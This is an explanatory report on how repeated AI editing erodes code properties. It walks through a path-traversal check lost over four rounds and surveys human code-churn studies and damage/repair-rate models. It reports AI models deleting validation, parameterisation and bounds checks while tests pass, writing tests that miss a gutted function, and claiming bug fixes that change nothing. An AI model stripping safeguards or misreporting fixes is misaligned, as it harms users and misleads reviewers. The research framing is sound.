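# How repeated AI editing can erode the safety, correctness and structure of code and documents

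## What does it mean for repeated editing to erode a property?

Language models often revise programs and documents in sequence, with each edit starting from the file the previous edit produced. Repeated editing erodes a property when the file had it at the start and loses it along the way, though nobody asked for the loss and each edit looked like an improvement.

Software engineers associate heavy code churn (the amount of code that people add, change or delete over a period) with defects in human projects. This raises the question of whether defects also accumulate with repeated AI edits. The question is hard to answer partly because the risk that comes with any change to working code, whoever makes it, has to be separated from any risks the model adds.

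### Terms

An *artifact* is what the model edits, such as a program, a code repository, a document or a configuration file. A *property* is something true of the artifact that should stay true, such as "only administrators can delete accounts". A *round* is one edit by the model, and each later round starts from the previous round's output.

A *coding agent* is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal and can both write and execute code (Willison, *What is agentic engineering?*). Its tools let it read files, edit them and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this loop works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The agent software sends the model the user's request together with standing instructions. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. The software runs the tool, appends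 the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model gives a final answer. One round of editing can contain hundreds of these steps.

A *regression* occurs when a change breaks behaviour that worked before. Programmers guard against this with *regression tests*, automatic checks that they rerun after each change to confirm that earlier behaviour still works. A *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker can exploit. The definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. *Static analysis* uses software to look for defects in code without running it, often by matching the code against known dangerous patterns.

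### An upload function over four rounds

For example, a web application might have a function that stores the pictures its users upload. The user supplies a file name, and the function must write the file inside the folder `/srv/uploads`. In a file path, `../` means "one folder up", so a user who names a file `../app/settings.py` could overwrite the application's settings. Security engineers call this attack path traversal, and the non-profit MITRE lists it as *CWE-22* in its public catalogue of software weaknesses.

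The original function therefore resolves the path before it writes anything, working out where any `../` leads. It then compares the result with the folder's name and rejects anything outside the folder. Its three tests check that it saves an ordinary picture in the folder, rejects program files, and rejects pictures above a size limit. No test uses a name containing `../`.

| Round | Request | What the model does | Visible tests | Files stay in the folder? |
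|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add caching | Keeps each user's remaining storage allowance in memory, to save a database lookup | Pass | Yes |
| 2 | Accept PDF files | Adds PDF to the permitted types, with a new test | Pass | Yes |
| 3 | Make uploads faster | Removes the step that resolves the path, because it reads the disk every time | Pass | No |
| 4 | Tidy up | Deletes the comparison with the folder's name, because it can never fail | Pass | No |

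The damage happens in round 3. For a name like `photo.png`, resolving the path changes nothing, so the faster version, which skips that step, gives the same result on every test. The comparison is still there and will reassure a reader who skims the code, but it now checks the raw text `/srv/uploads/../app/settings.py`. Every name passes because the function has just put the right folder at the front, and the operating system still follows the `../` when it writes the file.

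In round 4 the model deletes the check. By then the deletion is correct, because the comparison always succeeds and removing it doesn't change the code's behaviour. A reviewer who saw only this edit would have good reason to approve it. Someone who later searched the history for when the check disappeared would find round 4 and miss the earlier edit that did the harm.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from experiments with models from 2024 and 2025. Asked to "simplify the code", a model deleted a function named `validate_user_input` from a module that guarded a database. Two static analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, reported no new vulnerability. That result is defensible because the module still used parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the database command, but the module had lost one of its two layers of protection. In *Security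 Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), GPT-4o removed the parameterisation itself. Given only a general instruction to improve a database function, it did so in the second round while simplifying how the function built queries. Asked to make a memory-allocation function more efficient, it removed the bounds checks in the first round.

Human programmers lose protections in the same way. A change to path handling in version 2.4.49 of the Apache web server let outsiders reach files beyond the intended folder (Eissing, *CVE-2021-41773*, 2021). *regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory from the security firm Qualys, describes another case in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. In 2006 Mark Dowd reported a flaw in how the program handled a login timeout, and a later fix made the risky code safe with a single conditional line. In October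 2020 a developer revising the logging code accidentally removed that line. The vulnerability returned and stayed for more than three years, in software that Qualys ranks among the most secure in the world. DShield's *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH* adds that fixed vulnerabilities return somewhat regularly when developers write no test for the fix.

### Tested, stated and unwritten properties

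The upload function's properties are recorded in different places. Some are *tested*, such as the refusal of program files, which an automatic check confirms. Others are *stated* in the request, such as the round 2 requirement that the function accept PDFs. The rule that files stay inside the folder is *unwritten*. It was recorded only in the code that enforced it, so an edit to that code could remove both the rule and the evidence that it existed.

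Unwritten properties are the easiest to lose because their loss produces no signal. When a test fails, the agent gets an error message and usually repairs the code before it finishes. When an edit ignores the request, the user is likely to complain. But a missing path check has no visible effect until somebody uploads a hostile file. More generally, *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how a patch can follow the prompt, match the local style, pass the available tests and still violate a business rule that no one has put into the repository. If the team corrects the mistake only in conversation, the repository still has no way to reject the same patch next time.

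Agents could in principle close the gap by writing the missing tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents mostly test what a function should do, and rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. On one task, the benchmark replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with a line that returned zero. The test scenario GPT-5.4 had chosen checked only things that were still true after the replacement.

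Protective code is vulnerable for this reason. *OmniCode* (2026), another benchmark, lists removing or inverting such guards as a separate type of failure in agents' patches. Its examples include patches that deleted the check on whether an account is still active.

Static analysis can catch some problems that tests miss. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available evidence in four levels: the code parses, it passes the functional tests, a static analyser finds no serious problem, and an assessment of exploitability finds no route for an attacker. In one task, an agent running on the older model GPT-4o-mini had to repair code that passed outside input to the system's command line. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they all used harmless input, but the static analyser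 flagged the call. This sort of analyser recognises dangerous constructions that are present in the code, and is much less able to detect that a protective one is missing, as with the deleted validation function.

The loss of an unwritten property can also go unnoticed for several rounds of editing. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in a small scheduling library edited by Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The human developer's version of a change made certain names available throughout the module, and the agent's version did not. Both versions passed the tests for that change and for the next one. Later commits added code that relied on those names, and when they were applied to the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed, in code unrelated to the task.

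Writing a property down helps, though a sentence in a prompt is weaker protection than a test. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to preserve earlier requirements, and all six still broke some of them. The ranking of tested, stated and unwritten properties is based mainly on how the editing loop works; none of these studies directly compared how often each kind is lost.

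### The artifact and the agent's hold on its instructions

Over a long task, the artifact can deteriorate, as in the upload example. The agent can also lose track of what it was supposed to do, a separate problem called agent drift.

The second problem arises because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, while an agent's record of tool calls and outputs keeps growing. Bolin explains that when a conversation exceeds a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Suppose the owner of the upload function wrote in the first message that no file may leave the folder. Many steps later, that sentence may survive only in a summary, or not at all, and the agent may write a new import function without the check even though the code it can see is still sound.

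An experiment can isolate the artifact's effect by giving the agent no memory of earlier requests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including the current Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests. Each request started a fresh conversation, so only the code carried over. Depending on the model, a later request broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts. Forgetting within a long conversation cannot explain these losses. The agents never saw the tests, so the existing code was their only record of many of the lost properties.

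Ma and colleagues instead kept eight turns in a single conversation, where the code can get worse and the agent can also lose track of the requirements. Four of them classified 384 failures by hand. They attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, such as new validation that rejected input the original function had accepted, and 21.1% to lost context. Eight turns about one short function use little of a context window, so lost context could well cause a larger share of failures in tasks that run for hours.

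### Improvement loops, request chains and repair loops

Experiments on repeated editing also differ in the task they give the model at each step. They use one of three designs, and their results are hard to compare without knowing which design each experiment used.

In an *improvement loop*, the model receives much the same general request again and again. Shukla and colleagues took ten secure samples of C and Java code and put each through ten rounds under four families of prompts, one of which included "Please improve this code to make it better." Each output became the next input with no human in between, which they describe as a worst case. Nothing in such a loop marks the work as finished, and the model is asked for a change even when it would be best to leave the code alone. The design therefore measures, in large part, the harm done by unnecessary edits.

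In a *request chain*, the model gets a different request in every round, as in the upload example. Ma and colleagues used a fixed chain for 542 short Python tasks: write the function, add input validation, support wider input types, add caching, add a new feature, restructure the code into a class, add logging and use a faster algorithm. Cuadron and Gupta derived their chains from the commit histories of 140 real projects. Every edit in a chain has a purpose, and a new requirement may legitimately replace an old one, so the experimenter has to decide which old properties must still hold. Ma and colleagues settled this by rerunning each task's original tests after every turn, changing only how the tests call the function once it has become part of a class.

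A *repair loop* feeds reported errors back to the model until they are gone or the loop reaches its limit. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, write configurations for cloud infrastructure. They ran a validator and a security scanner on each result and returned the error messages to the model for up to five rounds. The danger is that fixing one error breaks something that was correct.

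Agyekum and Santos define a security regression as a check that passes in one round and fails in the next. This definition doesn't settle how to count mixed results. Suppose a configuration contains two encrypted storage areas and an edit leaves one of them unencrypted. The encryption check now passes for one area and fails for the other. Counting such mixed results as regressions roughly quadruples the share of scenarios that contain a regression. Agyekum and Santos prefer the stricter count, which excludes mixed results and therefore misses an edit that exposes one of the two areas.

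Ordinary human development most resembles a request chain with repairs mixed in. Developers rarely spend ten rounds improving a finished function that nobody has complained about. In a comparison with human code churn, evidence from request chains therefore deserves the most weight, and evidence from improvement loops the least.

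## In human projects, does code that changes more have more defects?

Usually it does. In several large projects, the parts that programmers changed most also had the most defects. It is much less clear whether the changes caused the defects, and some heavily edited systems have become more reliable over time.

### Early theories of software aging

In the 1970s Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of OS/360, an IBM operating system, and Lehman's "laws" of software evolution grew out of this work. The first law is that people must keep changing a program that is in use, or it becomes steadily less useful. The second is that those changes make the program more complex unless somebody works to simplify it. In *Software Aging* (1994), David Parnas similarly argued that programs age when nobody updates them, and also when people who do not understand the original design change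 them, which he called "ignorant surgery". According to *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 2000), Lehman and Belady also described how a growing system may reach a point where each further change causes, on average, one new fault, so that fixing faults no longer reduces their number.

### Counting changes and counting faults

John Munson and Sebastian Elbaum gave code churn an early formal definition in 1998. They distinguished code delta, the net change in a program's complexity between two builds, from code churn, the total amount of change. Measured in lines, a module that gains 50 lines one week and loses 50 the next has a delta of zero and a churn of 100. Munson and Elbaum studied an embedded real-time system with 300,000 lines of C in 3,700 modules. Nagappan and Ball (2005) report in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict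 System Defect Density* that churn was among the measures that correlated most strongly with problem reports in that study. Nikora and Munson (2006) describe a linear relationship between churn and the rate at which new faults enter a system in *Building high-quality software fault predictors*.

Graves and colleagues examined a 1.5-million-line part of a telephone switching system, which a few hundred developers had changed about 130,000 times. Using only records up to 31 March 1994, they tried to predict how many faults each of 80 modules would have over the next two years. The number of past changes predicted faults much better than the module's length did. Once they accounted for the number of changes, neither the module's length nor the number of developers who had worked on it added anything useful.

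For modules that went into both the US and the international versions of the product, their simplest model based on changes amounts to:

expected faults ≈ 19.1 × (past changes ÷ 1,000)^1.05

A module with 2,500 past changes would have about 50 faults in the two years, and one with 5,000 would have about 104. The exponent would be well above 1 if changes to heavily changed modules were riskier than changes to other modules. Graves and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from 1, so faults rose roughly in proportion to changes. That gives no sign of the accelerating decline that Lehman and Belady feared, although the model compares different modules at one date and does not follow a single module as it ages.

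Recent changes added more to a module's expected faults than old ones did. In the best model, the amount each change adds depends on the change's size and falls by about half every year. Graves and colleagues explain that people have already either fixed old changes or shown them to be free of faults. The exact rate of decline is uncertain, because the best-fitting rate was 16 times as high when they repeated the analysis on a one-year period.

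### Relative churn in Windows

Relative churn divides the amount of change by the size of the component, because the same number of changed lines is a larger share of a small component than of a large one. Suppose programmers add or change 2,000 lines in each of two components, one with 200,000 lines and the other with 8,000. Absolute churn is the same for both, but relative churn is 2,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A quarter of the second component is new or altered code, while almost all of the first is code that people have already used and tested.

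Nagappan and Ball tested this idea on Windows Server 2003. They measured how much 2,465 compiled program files, with about 45 million lines of source code, changed between the original release and the first service pack, a bundle of updates. They then tested how well these changes explained each file's defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines. Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines and the number of changes, explained only 5% of the variation in defect density. Eight relative measures explained 81%. When they fitted the relative model to two thirds of the program files and applied it to the rest, its ranking of those files by defect density closely matched the real one.

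Relative churn did better partly because defect density is also relative to size. A large program file can have thousands of changed lines and still have few defects per line, so absolute churn is a poor guide to density. Part of the improvement may also arise because the share of lines changed and the defect density are both divided by the number of lines, so small program files can score high on both even if changes and defects are unrelated. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the share of source files changed, which involves no line counts, correlated with defect density almost as strongly.

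The table shows that the eight measures differed a great deal in their rank correlation with defect density. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. "Lines worked on" includes added, changed and deleted lines.

| Relative measure | Rank correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Added and changed lines ÷ total lines | 0.88 |
| Source files changed ÷ all source files | 0.87 |
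| Deleted lines ÷ total lines | 0.80 |
| Weeks of editing ÷ all source files | 0.73 |
| Lines worked on ÷ weeks of editing | 0.37 |
| Number of changes ÷ source files changed | 0.29 |
| Added and changed lines ÷ deleted lines | 0.29 |
| Lines worked on ÷ number of changes | 0.26 |

The number of changes per changed file is the measure closest to repeated editing, and its correlation with defects is only 0.29. In Windows, the share of a component that people had rewritten predicted its defects far better than how often they had returned to the same files. However, the data leave out some repeated edits, because the version control system records a change only when a developer checks a file back in. Ten edits before one check-in count as a single change.

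The study covers one very large product from one company. Nagappan and Ball (2006) followed up on the same operating system in *Explaining Failures Using Software Dependences and Churn Metrics*. They found that churn, together with measures of how components depend on one another, also helped to predict failures after release.

### Vulnerabilities and faulty fixes

Vulnerabilities are much rarer than ordinary defects, so they are harder to predict from the same data. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) examined 28 measures for the files of the Firefox browser and Red Hat's Linux kernel. In both projects, 24 of the measures distinguished vulnerable files from the others. Models that combined complexity, churn and developer activity found more than 80% of the known vulnerable files and wrongly flagged less than 25% of the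 rest.

Even at that accuracy, most warnings are false. Suppose 300 of a project's 10,000 files contain a vulnerability. A model that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other files would flag 240 vulnerable files and 1,940 clean ones. Such a model can help a security team decide where to look first, but a file with high churn is still probably free of known vulnerabilities.

In *When a Patch Goes Bad*, Meneely and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 commits (recorded sets of changes) that had contributed the vulnerable code. On average, these commits had more than twice as much churn as other commits, even relative to the size of the code they changed. A commit was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to the code.

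Bug fixes also carry risk. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) examined fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program happen to run, were wrong most often, at 39%.

These rates are far below Lehman and Belady's breaking point. If every wrong fix needs one further fix, and the further fixes fail equally often, developers need between 117 and 132 fixes to clear 100 bugs. The number of bugs still falls, but more slowly than a count of the fixes would suggest. Vulnerabilities can also return after a successful repair, as one did in OpenSSH. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (Shimmi, Synovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that vulnerabilities often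 persist or re-emerge even after developers fix them.

### Systems that improved while people changed them

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found evidence that old code can become more secure even while a system is under constant development. The study covered 15 versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Foundational code, meaning code that was in the first version studied and had not been altered since, made up 61% of the lines in the latest version. The rate at which people reported vulnerabilities dating from the first version fell over the period. The improvement was slow, since the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

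This result fits a link between churn and defects. Foundational code is by definition unchanged, and developers had years to find its flaws. Graves and colleagues similarly found that a module in the telephone system whose code was a year older on average had about a third fewer faults than an otherwise similar one. OpenBSD is therefore a counterexample to the idea that software decays with age alone, but it gives less evidence about code that people keep rewriting.

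In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) ran the same automatic checks on every version of the Linux kernel released between late 2003 and mid-2011, looking for about a dozen kinds of fault, such as using memory after freeing it or taking a lock without releasing it. Versions with more churn tended to contain more new faults, but not in proportion to the churn. Average churn rose from 138 modifications a day in the first ten versions after 2.6.0 to 309 in the last ten, yet the number of new faults per modification was highest in the first group and never returned to that level.

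Over the same period the kernel's code grew by 160% and the number of these faults by only 12.5%, so faults per line fell by 57%. Developers added faults at a growing rate, but in many versions they removed more than they added. Earlier, between Linux 1.0 and 2.4.1, the code had grown 17-fold and the faults 33-fold. Faults per line therefore rose in one period and fell in another, although the code kept changing throughout both.

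These checks were a form of static analysis, so they would mostly have missed the loss of an unwritten rule. The kernel may therefore have improved more on faults that tools can find than on other faults.

The link also varies between projects. Shrikanth and Menzies (2020), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, used data from 37 open-source projects to test ten beliefs from an earlier survey of 395 practitioners. For each release, they measured earlier changes to each file and counted the bugs that developers fixed in it over the next six months. The median rank correlation with later bugs was 0.45 for lines added to a file, 0.43 for lines removed and 0.51 for the number of commits. Shrikanth and Menzies treat values from 0.4 to 0.49 as weak support and anything lower as no support. In large releases, the three correlations were lower, between 0.33 and 0.41.

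The typical relationship is probably weaker than these medians suggest, because Shrikanth and Menzies left out releases where the correlation was not statistically significant. Support for the beliefs also tended to fade as projects matured. Shrikanth and Menzies conclude that many effects appear in one release and disappear in later ones, which would explain why developers believe things that were true of their previous project.

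The evidence for one belief about churn was much stronger. Commits that added and removed more lines tended to be followed by more bugs, with a median correlation of 0.71. But Shrikanth and Menzies scored each commit by adding up the later bugs in all the files it touched. Commits that touch more files usually have both more changed lines and more bugs to add up, so some of the correlation comes from the scoring method.

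### Why churn can predict defects without causing them

Every defect in a program was introduced by some edit, but this does not mean that another edit to a given piece of code raises the number of defects it contains. A correlation between churn and defects across files cannot establish this either, because developers do not choose at random which files to change.

Developers often change important code, and people find more of its defects because they use it heavily. A large file has more lines that may need changing and more lines that may be wrong. Code that was poor from the start needs more repairs, and every repair adds to its churn.

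A small example shows how strong this last effect can be. Suppose two files of equal size reach users, one with 20 bugs and the other with 2. Over the next year, developers fix half the bugs in each file, using one commit per bug and introducing no new bugs. The first file now has 10 commits and 10 remaining bugs, and the second has 1 of each. Churn predicts the remaining bugs perfectly, even though every commit removed a bug.

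This problem arises in the telephone data. Graves and colleagues built a rival model that ignored changes and assumed only that each module would keep its share of the faults from the previous two years. It predicted future faults about as well as a model that used the number of changes and the age of the code. The theory that changes cause faults therefore explained the data no better than the theory that faulty modules stay faulty. Their best model, which also used the size and date of each change, did beat the rival, and a gap that large appeared in only about 4% of their simulations. This is some evidence that the changes themselves matter, since a module's general quality would not explain why large, recent changes are especially informative.

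Relative churn corrects for a component's size but not for its importance or earlier bugs. This matters in the Windows study because a service pack consists largely of repairs, so the components that people changed most may have been the ones that most needed repair.

Meneely and colleagues traced vulnerabilities back to their origins, which avoids counting repairs as evidence of harm. However, a large commit does more work than a small one, and splitting it into ten smaller commits might produce the same total number of defects. The finding supports closer review of large commits, but it doesn't show that the same work would be safer in many small rounds.

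Churn also combines edits with very different risks. In *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that 41.3% of commits contained refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. In one commit, developers replaced 20 lines across nine files just to add modifiers, keywords that set how the program may use a variable. A tool that predicts defects from measures such as the size and spread of a change flagged the commit as likely to introduce a bug. Refactoring carries less risk only if it really does preserve behaviour. Niu and colleagues also cite studies in which commits that contained refactoring were more likely to introduce bugs. The faster path handling in the upload example would have looked harmless too.

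Some churn involves hardly any decisions about the program. Muzammil, Ur Rehman and colleagues looked for the lines that changed most often in 91 software repositories in *Source Code Hotspots* (2026). The most common pattern, at 26%, was a fixed version number that people or automated tools kept updating. Automated accounts made 74% of the edits to these lines. A line that changes every week because a library has a new version has high churn, but we can learn little from its history about the danger of editing program logic.

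More detailed measures of code changes predicted defects better than simple counts did. *Comparing Fine-Grained Source Code Changes And Code Churn For Bug Prediction* (Giger, Pinzger and Gall, 2011) found that a finer record of changes in projects from the Eclipse programming environment predicted bugs significantly better than the number of modified lines. *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes* (Hassan, 2009) found that a measure of how widely changes were scattered predicted faults better than the number of earlier changes or earlier faults. These results suggest that a count of lines or rounds of editing is a rough substitute for more specific measures, such as how many decisions an edit involves and how much of the program a person must understand to make it safely.

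### What would have to hold for AI edits

The human findings concern edits made over months or years by people who remembered some earlier decisions and whose colleagues checked their work. The findings would apply to AI edits only to the extent that those edits are made under similar conditions.

#### Rate of change

In human projects, time between changes gives people a chance to find mistakes. Half the faults that Palix and colleagues tracked in Linux took more than a year to disappear. A coding agent can edit the same file dozens of times in a day, before any user has run the result. If each edit is as likely to introduce a fault as a human edit, more faults will appear per day, and more of them will still be present when the next edit begins. Later code may then depend on the faulty behaviour. Automated tests can run as fast as the agent edits, which reduces this problem, but only for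 the properties they check.

Ten rounds of AI editing in an experiment may not correspond to ten human commits. An experiment may count every model response as a round, whereas a developer may spend an afternoon trying, testing and discarding edits before making one commit.

#### Review

Linux developers could double their rate of change without more faults per change in a system where maintainers had to accept each patch. But human reviewers may miss more defects as churn rises. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the file had more earlier commits or the change spanned more directories, and more likely to catch one when the change was a bug fix.

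Reviewers were also more likely to catch problems visible in a few lines, such as an unsafe function or a wrong buffer size, than problems with input validation and authentication. Edits can remove validation or authentication without breaking a visible feature. If an AI agent makes larger or more frequent changes and the same people review them, these results suggest that reviewers will miss more vulnerabilities per change. The human figures may overstate the risk if the agent's changes are small and people or tools check each one carefully.

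#### Memory of why the code is as it is

Parnas's "ignorant surgery" seems to be the part of the old theory most relevant to agents. Studies of human projects repeatedly link faults to unfamiliarity with the code. Besides the Apache result on new developers, Yin and colleagues found that 27% of wrong fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved. Palix and colleagues found that developers with a shorter record of work on Linux were more likely to submit faulty patches. In the 37 open-source projects, one of the strongest signs of later bugs in a file was a high share of contributors who had each made less than 5% of its changes (median correlation 0.63).

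An agent that starts each task in a fresh conversation, as in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, is like a newcomer every time. It can read code much faster than a human newcomer, and it can search the project's history for the reason behind a strange line, but only if somebody recorded that reason. An experienced maintainer may remember an attack from five years ago that nobody documented in a test or comment, and the agent can't recover that knowledge from the repository.

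#### Who chooses the edits

In human projects, buggy code attracts edits, so it is hard to tell whether the edits caused the defects or the defects prompted the edits. In an experiment with an AI model, researchers can start with sound code, set the number of rounds of editing and compare the result with the original. If a property held at the start and fails after an edit, that edit broke it. Researchers can therefore test whether editing causes defects, which they could not do in the studies of churn in Windows or the telephone system. Field data on churn in projects that use AI have the same confounding problem as the human studies, and teams may also give agents different kinds of work than they keep for themselves.

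The experiments, especially those that use improvement loops, have the opposite weakness because they can include edits that a developer would have had no reason to request. A fair comparison with the human studies therefore needs to count defects per useful change as well as per round.

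## How do small errors per edit add up over many rounds?

A damage rate that looks negligible for one edit can ruin most artifacts over dozens of edits if nothing repairs the damage. If later edits repair some of it, the share of correct artifacts settles at a level that depends on the repair rate relative to the damage rate. When small models fixed bugs blindly, their measured rates implied that this share would be very low. Stronger models have much better rates, but the main measurements cover only a single round.

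### Damage without repair

The *damage rate*, b, is the probability that one edit turns a correct artifact into an incorrect one. If b is the same in every round and no edit restores what an earlier one broke, an artifact is still correct after n rounds with probability

(1 − b)^n

At a damage rate of b = 2% per round, 82% of artifacts are still correct after ten rounds, 50% after 34 and 13% after 100. The number of rounds it takes to damage half of them is roughly 70 divided by the damage rate in per cent.

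A program or document normally has many properties that an edit could destroy. Suppose a program has fifty, and each edit has a 0.1% chance of destroying any particular one. If the losses are independent, an edit leaves all fifty intact with probability 0.999^50, or about 95%, so the damage rate for the whole program is about 5% per edit. After 14 edits, the program has more likely than not lost at least one property. If the chance were 2% for each property, a single edit would leave all fifty intact only 36% of the time.

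This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because losses tend to cluster. An edit that discards a whole function may destroy ten properties and leave the other forty intact. But the calculation shows why damage rates from different experiments are hard to compare. An experimenter who checks three properties will find less damage than one who checks fifty, even if the edits are identical.

### Damage with repair

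The *repair rate*, a, is the probability that one edit turns an incorrect artifact into a correct one. If 1,000 correct programs are edited with a damage rate of 2% and a repair rate of 10%, the first round breaks 20 of them. The second breaks about 20 more and repairs 2, which leaves about 962 correct. As broken programs accumulate, each round repairs more of them, until repairs equal losses. This happens at about 833 correct programs, when each round breaks about 17 and repairs as many.

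In general, if q is the share of correct artifacts before a round, the share after it is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

The share stops changing when the losses, qb, equal the gains, (1 − q)a. Solving for q gives a long-run share of a/(a + b), here 0.10 ÷ 0.12 = 83%. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from that level by 1 − a − b, so the share after n rounds is

a/(a + b) + (q₀ − a/(a + b)) × (1 − a − b)^n

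where q₀ is the share at the start. In the example, 88% of the programs are correct after ten rounds and 85% after twenty.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) uses the same equations to work out when to stop editing. Another round lowers the expected share of correct programs whenever the current share is above a/(a + b). With the rates in the example, one more round with the same model and prompt lowers a batch that is 90% correct to 89.2%, but raises a batch that is 50% correct to 54%.

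The repair rate also differs between properties. It is probably close to zero for an unwritten property whose loss produces no signal, such as the path check in the upload function. If so, the first formula applies.

### A hundred rounds of blind bug-fixing

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured both rates over long chains of edits. They chose 20 programming-contest problems at random and, for each one, took 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. The programs were typically about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's hidden tests, which averaged 23 per problem.

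In every round, the model received the current program and a note that it might or might not contain bugs. The model got no test results, earlier versions or description of the problem, so it had to guess the program's purpose from the code. The chains ran for up to 100 rounds.

The experiment used two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two ways of editing. In whole-file editing, the model wrote the entire corrected program. In search-and-replace editing, it named the most important bug, quoted the lines to change and supplied new ones. Wang-Lin and colleagues ran each model with each way of editing, once with the model always choosing the most probable next piece of text and once with some randomness in the choice.

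The table gives the repair rate followed by the damage rate, in per cent per round. A program that started out correct can count towards the repair rate if one edit breaks it and a later edit repairs it.

| Model and edit format | Programs at the start | Most probable text: repair / damage | Random choice: repair / damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, search-and-replace | Correct | 6.2 / 29.3 | 2.0 / 21.6 |
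| Gemini, search-and-replace | Incorrect | 2.3 / 26.1 | 0.7 / 18.7 |
| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 4.0 / 16.5 | 0.3 / 1.5 |
| Gemini, whole file | Incorrect | 10.1 / 7.3 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen, search-and-replace | Correct | 4.1 / 42.4 | 0.5 / 19.0 |
| Qwen, search-and-replace | Incorrect | 0.4 / 44.0 | 0.0 / 39.1 |
| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 1.6 / 9.9 | 0.8 / 1.6 |
| Qwen, whole file | Incorrect | 1.9 / 6.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |

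The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 pairs. Search-and-replace edits did far more damage per round than whole-file edits, although each was supposed to fix only one bug. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a local change may need a second change elsewhere to compensate. They also suspect that a model often has one preferred way of writing a program, and may mistake an unfamiliar but correct solution for a bug when it has to work within someone else's version.

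With the values in the first row of the table, a = 0.062 and b = 0.293, the long-run share of correct programs is 0.062 ÷ 0.355, or about 17%. If all the programs were correct at the start, 27% would be correct after five rounds and 18% after ten.

These figures illustrate the formula but are poor forecasts. Under the formula, the long-run share should not depend on whether programs started out correct. But in the Gemini whole-file rows, the rates for programs that started out correct imply a long-run share of 20%, while the rates for those that started out incorrect imply 58%.

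### Why real chains depart from the formula

One reason is that in many chains the program stops changing. A program is at a *fixed point* when the model returns it unaltered. If the model always outputs the most probable text and is given only the current program, it will return the same program in every later round, so those rounds will neither add errors nor fix existing ones.

A fixed point doesn't always mean the model found the program correct. In some search-and-replace chains, the model reported a bug and then replaced the lines with identical ones. In others, it quoted lines that weren't in the file, so the software had nothing to replace.

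Fixed points probably also explain why the damage rate for Gemini's whole-file edits was 16.5% when the model always chose the most probable text but only 1.5% when its choices were random. In the first setting, Wang-Lin and colleagues ended a chain as soon as a version recurred, so programs that had stopped changing contributed few rounds to the average. They didn't apply this rule to the random chains, which may therefore include many rounds with little change that lowered the average.

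Programs also differ in how easily an edit breaks them. Suppose that edits never break half of a set of correct programs, and that each round breaks 20% of those still correct in the other half. The first round breaks 10% of the whole set. After ten rounds, 55% of the programs are still correct, compared with 35% if every round had broken 10% of those still correct. More survive because the vulnerable programs tend to break early, leaving mostly robust ones.

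An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows this sort of departure after only three rounds. They gave 30 faulty Python functions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and made it revise each one three times, even if the code was already correct. They ran this five times per function. When the model received up-to-date test results before each revision, the function was correct in 82.0% of runs after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. We can calculate from these figures and the number of runs that had been correct at any point that the second revision broke 26 of 123 correct functions and repaired 4 of 27 incorrect ones. At those rates, only 58% would have been correct after the third revision, instead of 69.3%.

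Two things could explain the better result. The functions that survived the second revision may have been harder to break, and the newly broken ones were only one edit away from a correct version. In a separate test on 27 tasks, all the correct functions that this model broke came from four tasks.

### False fixes that never end

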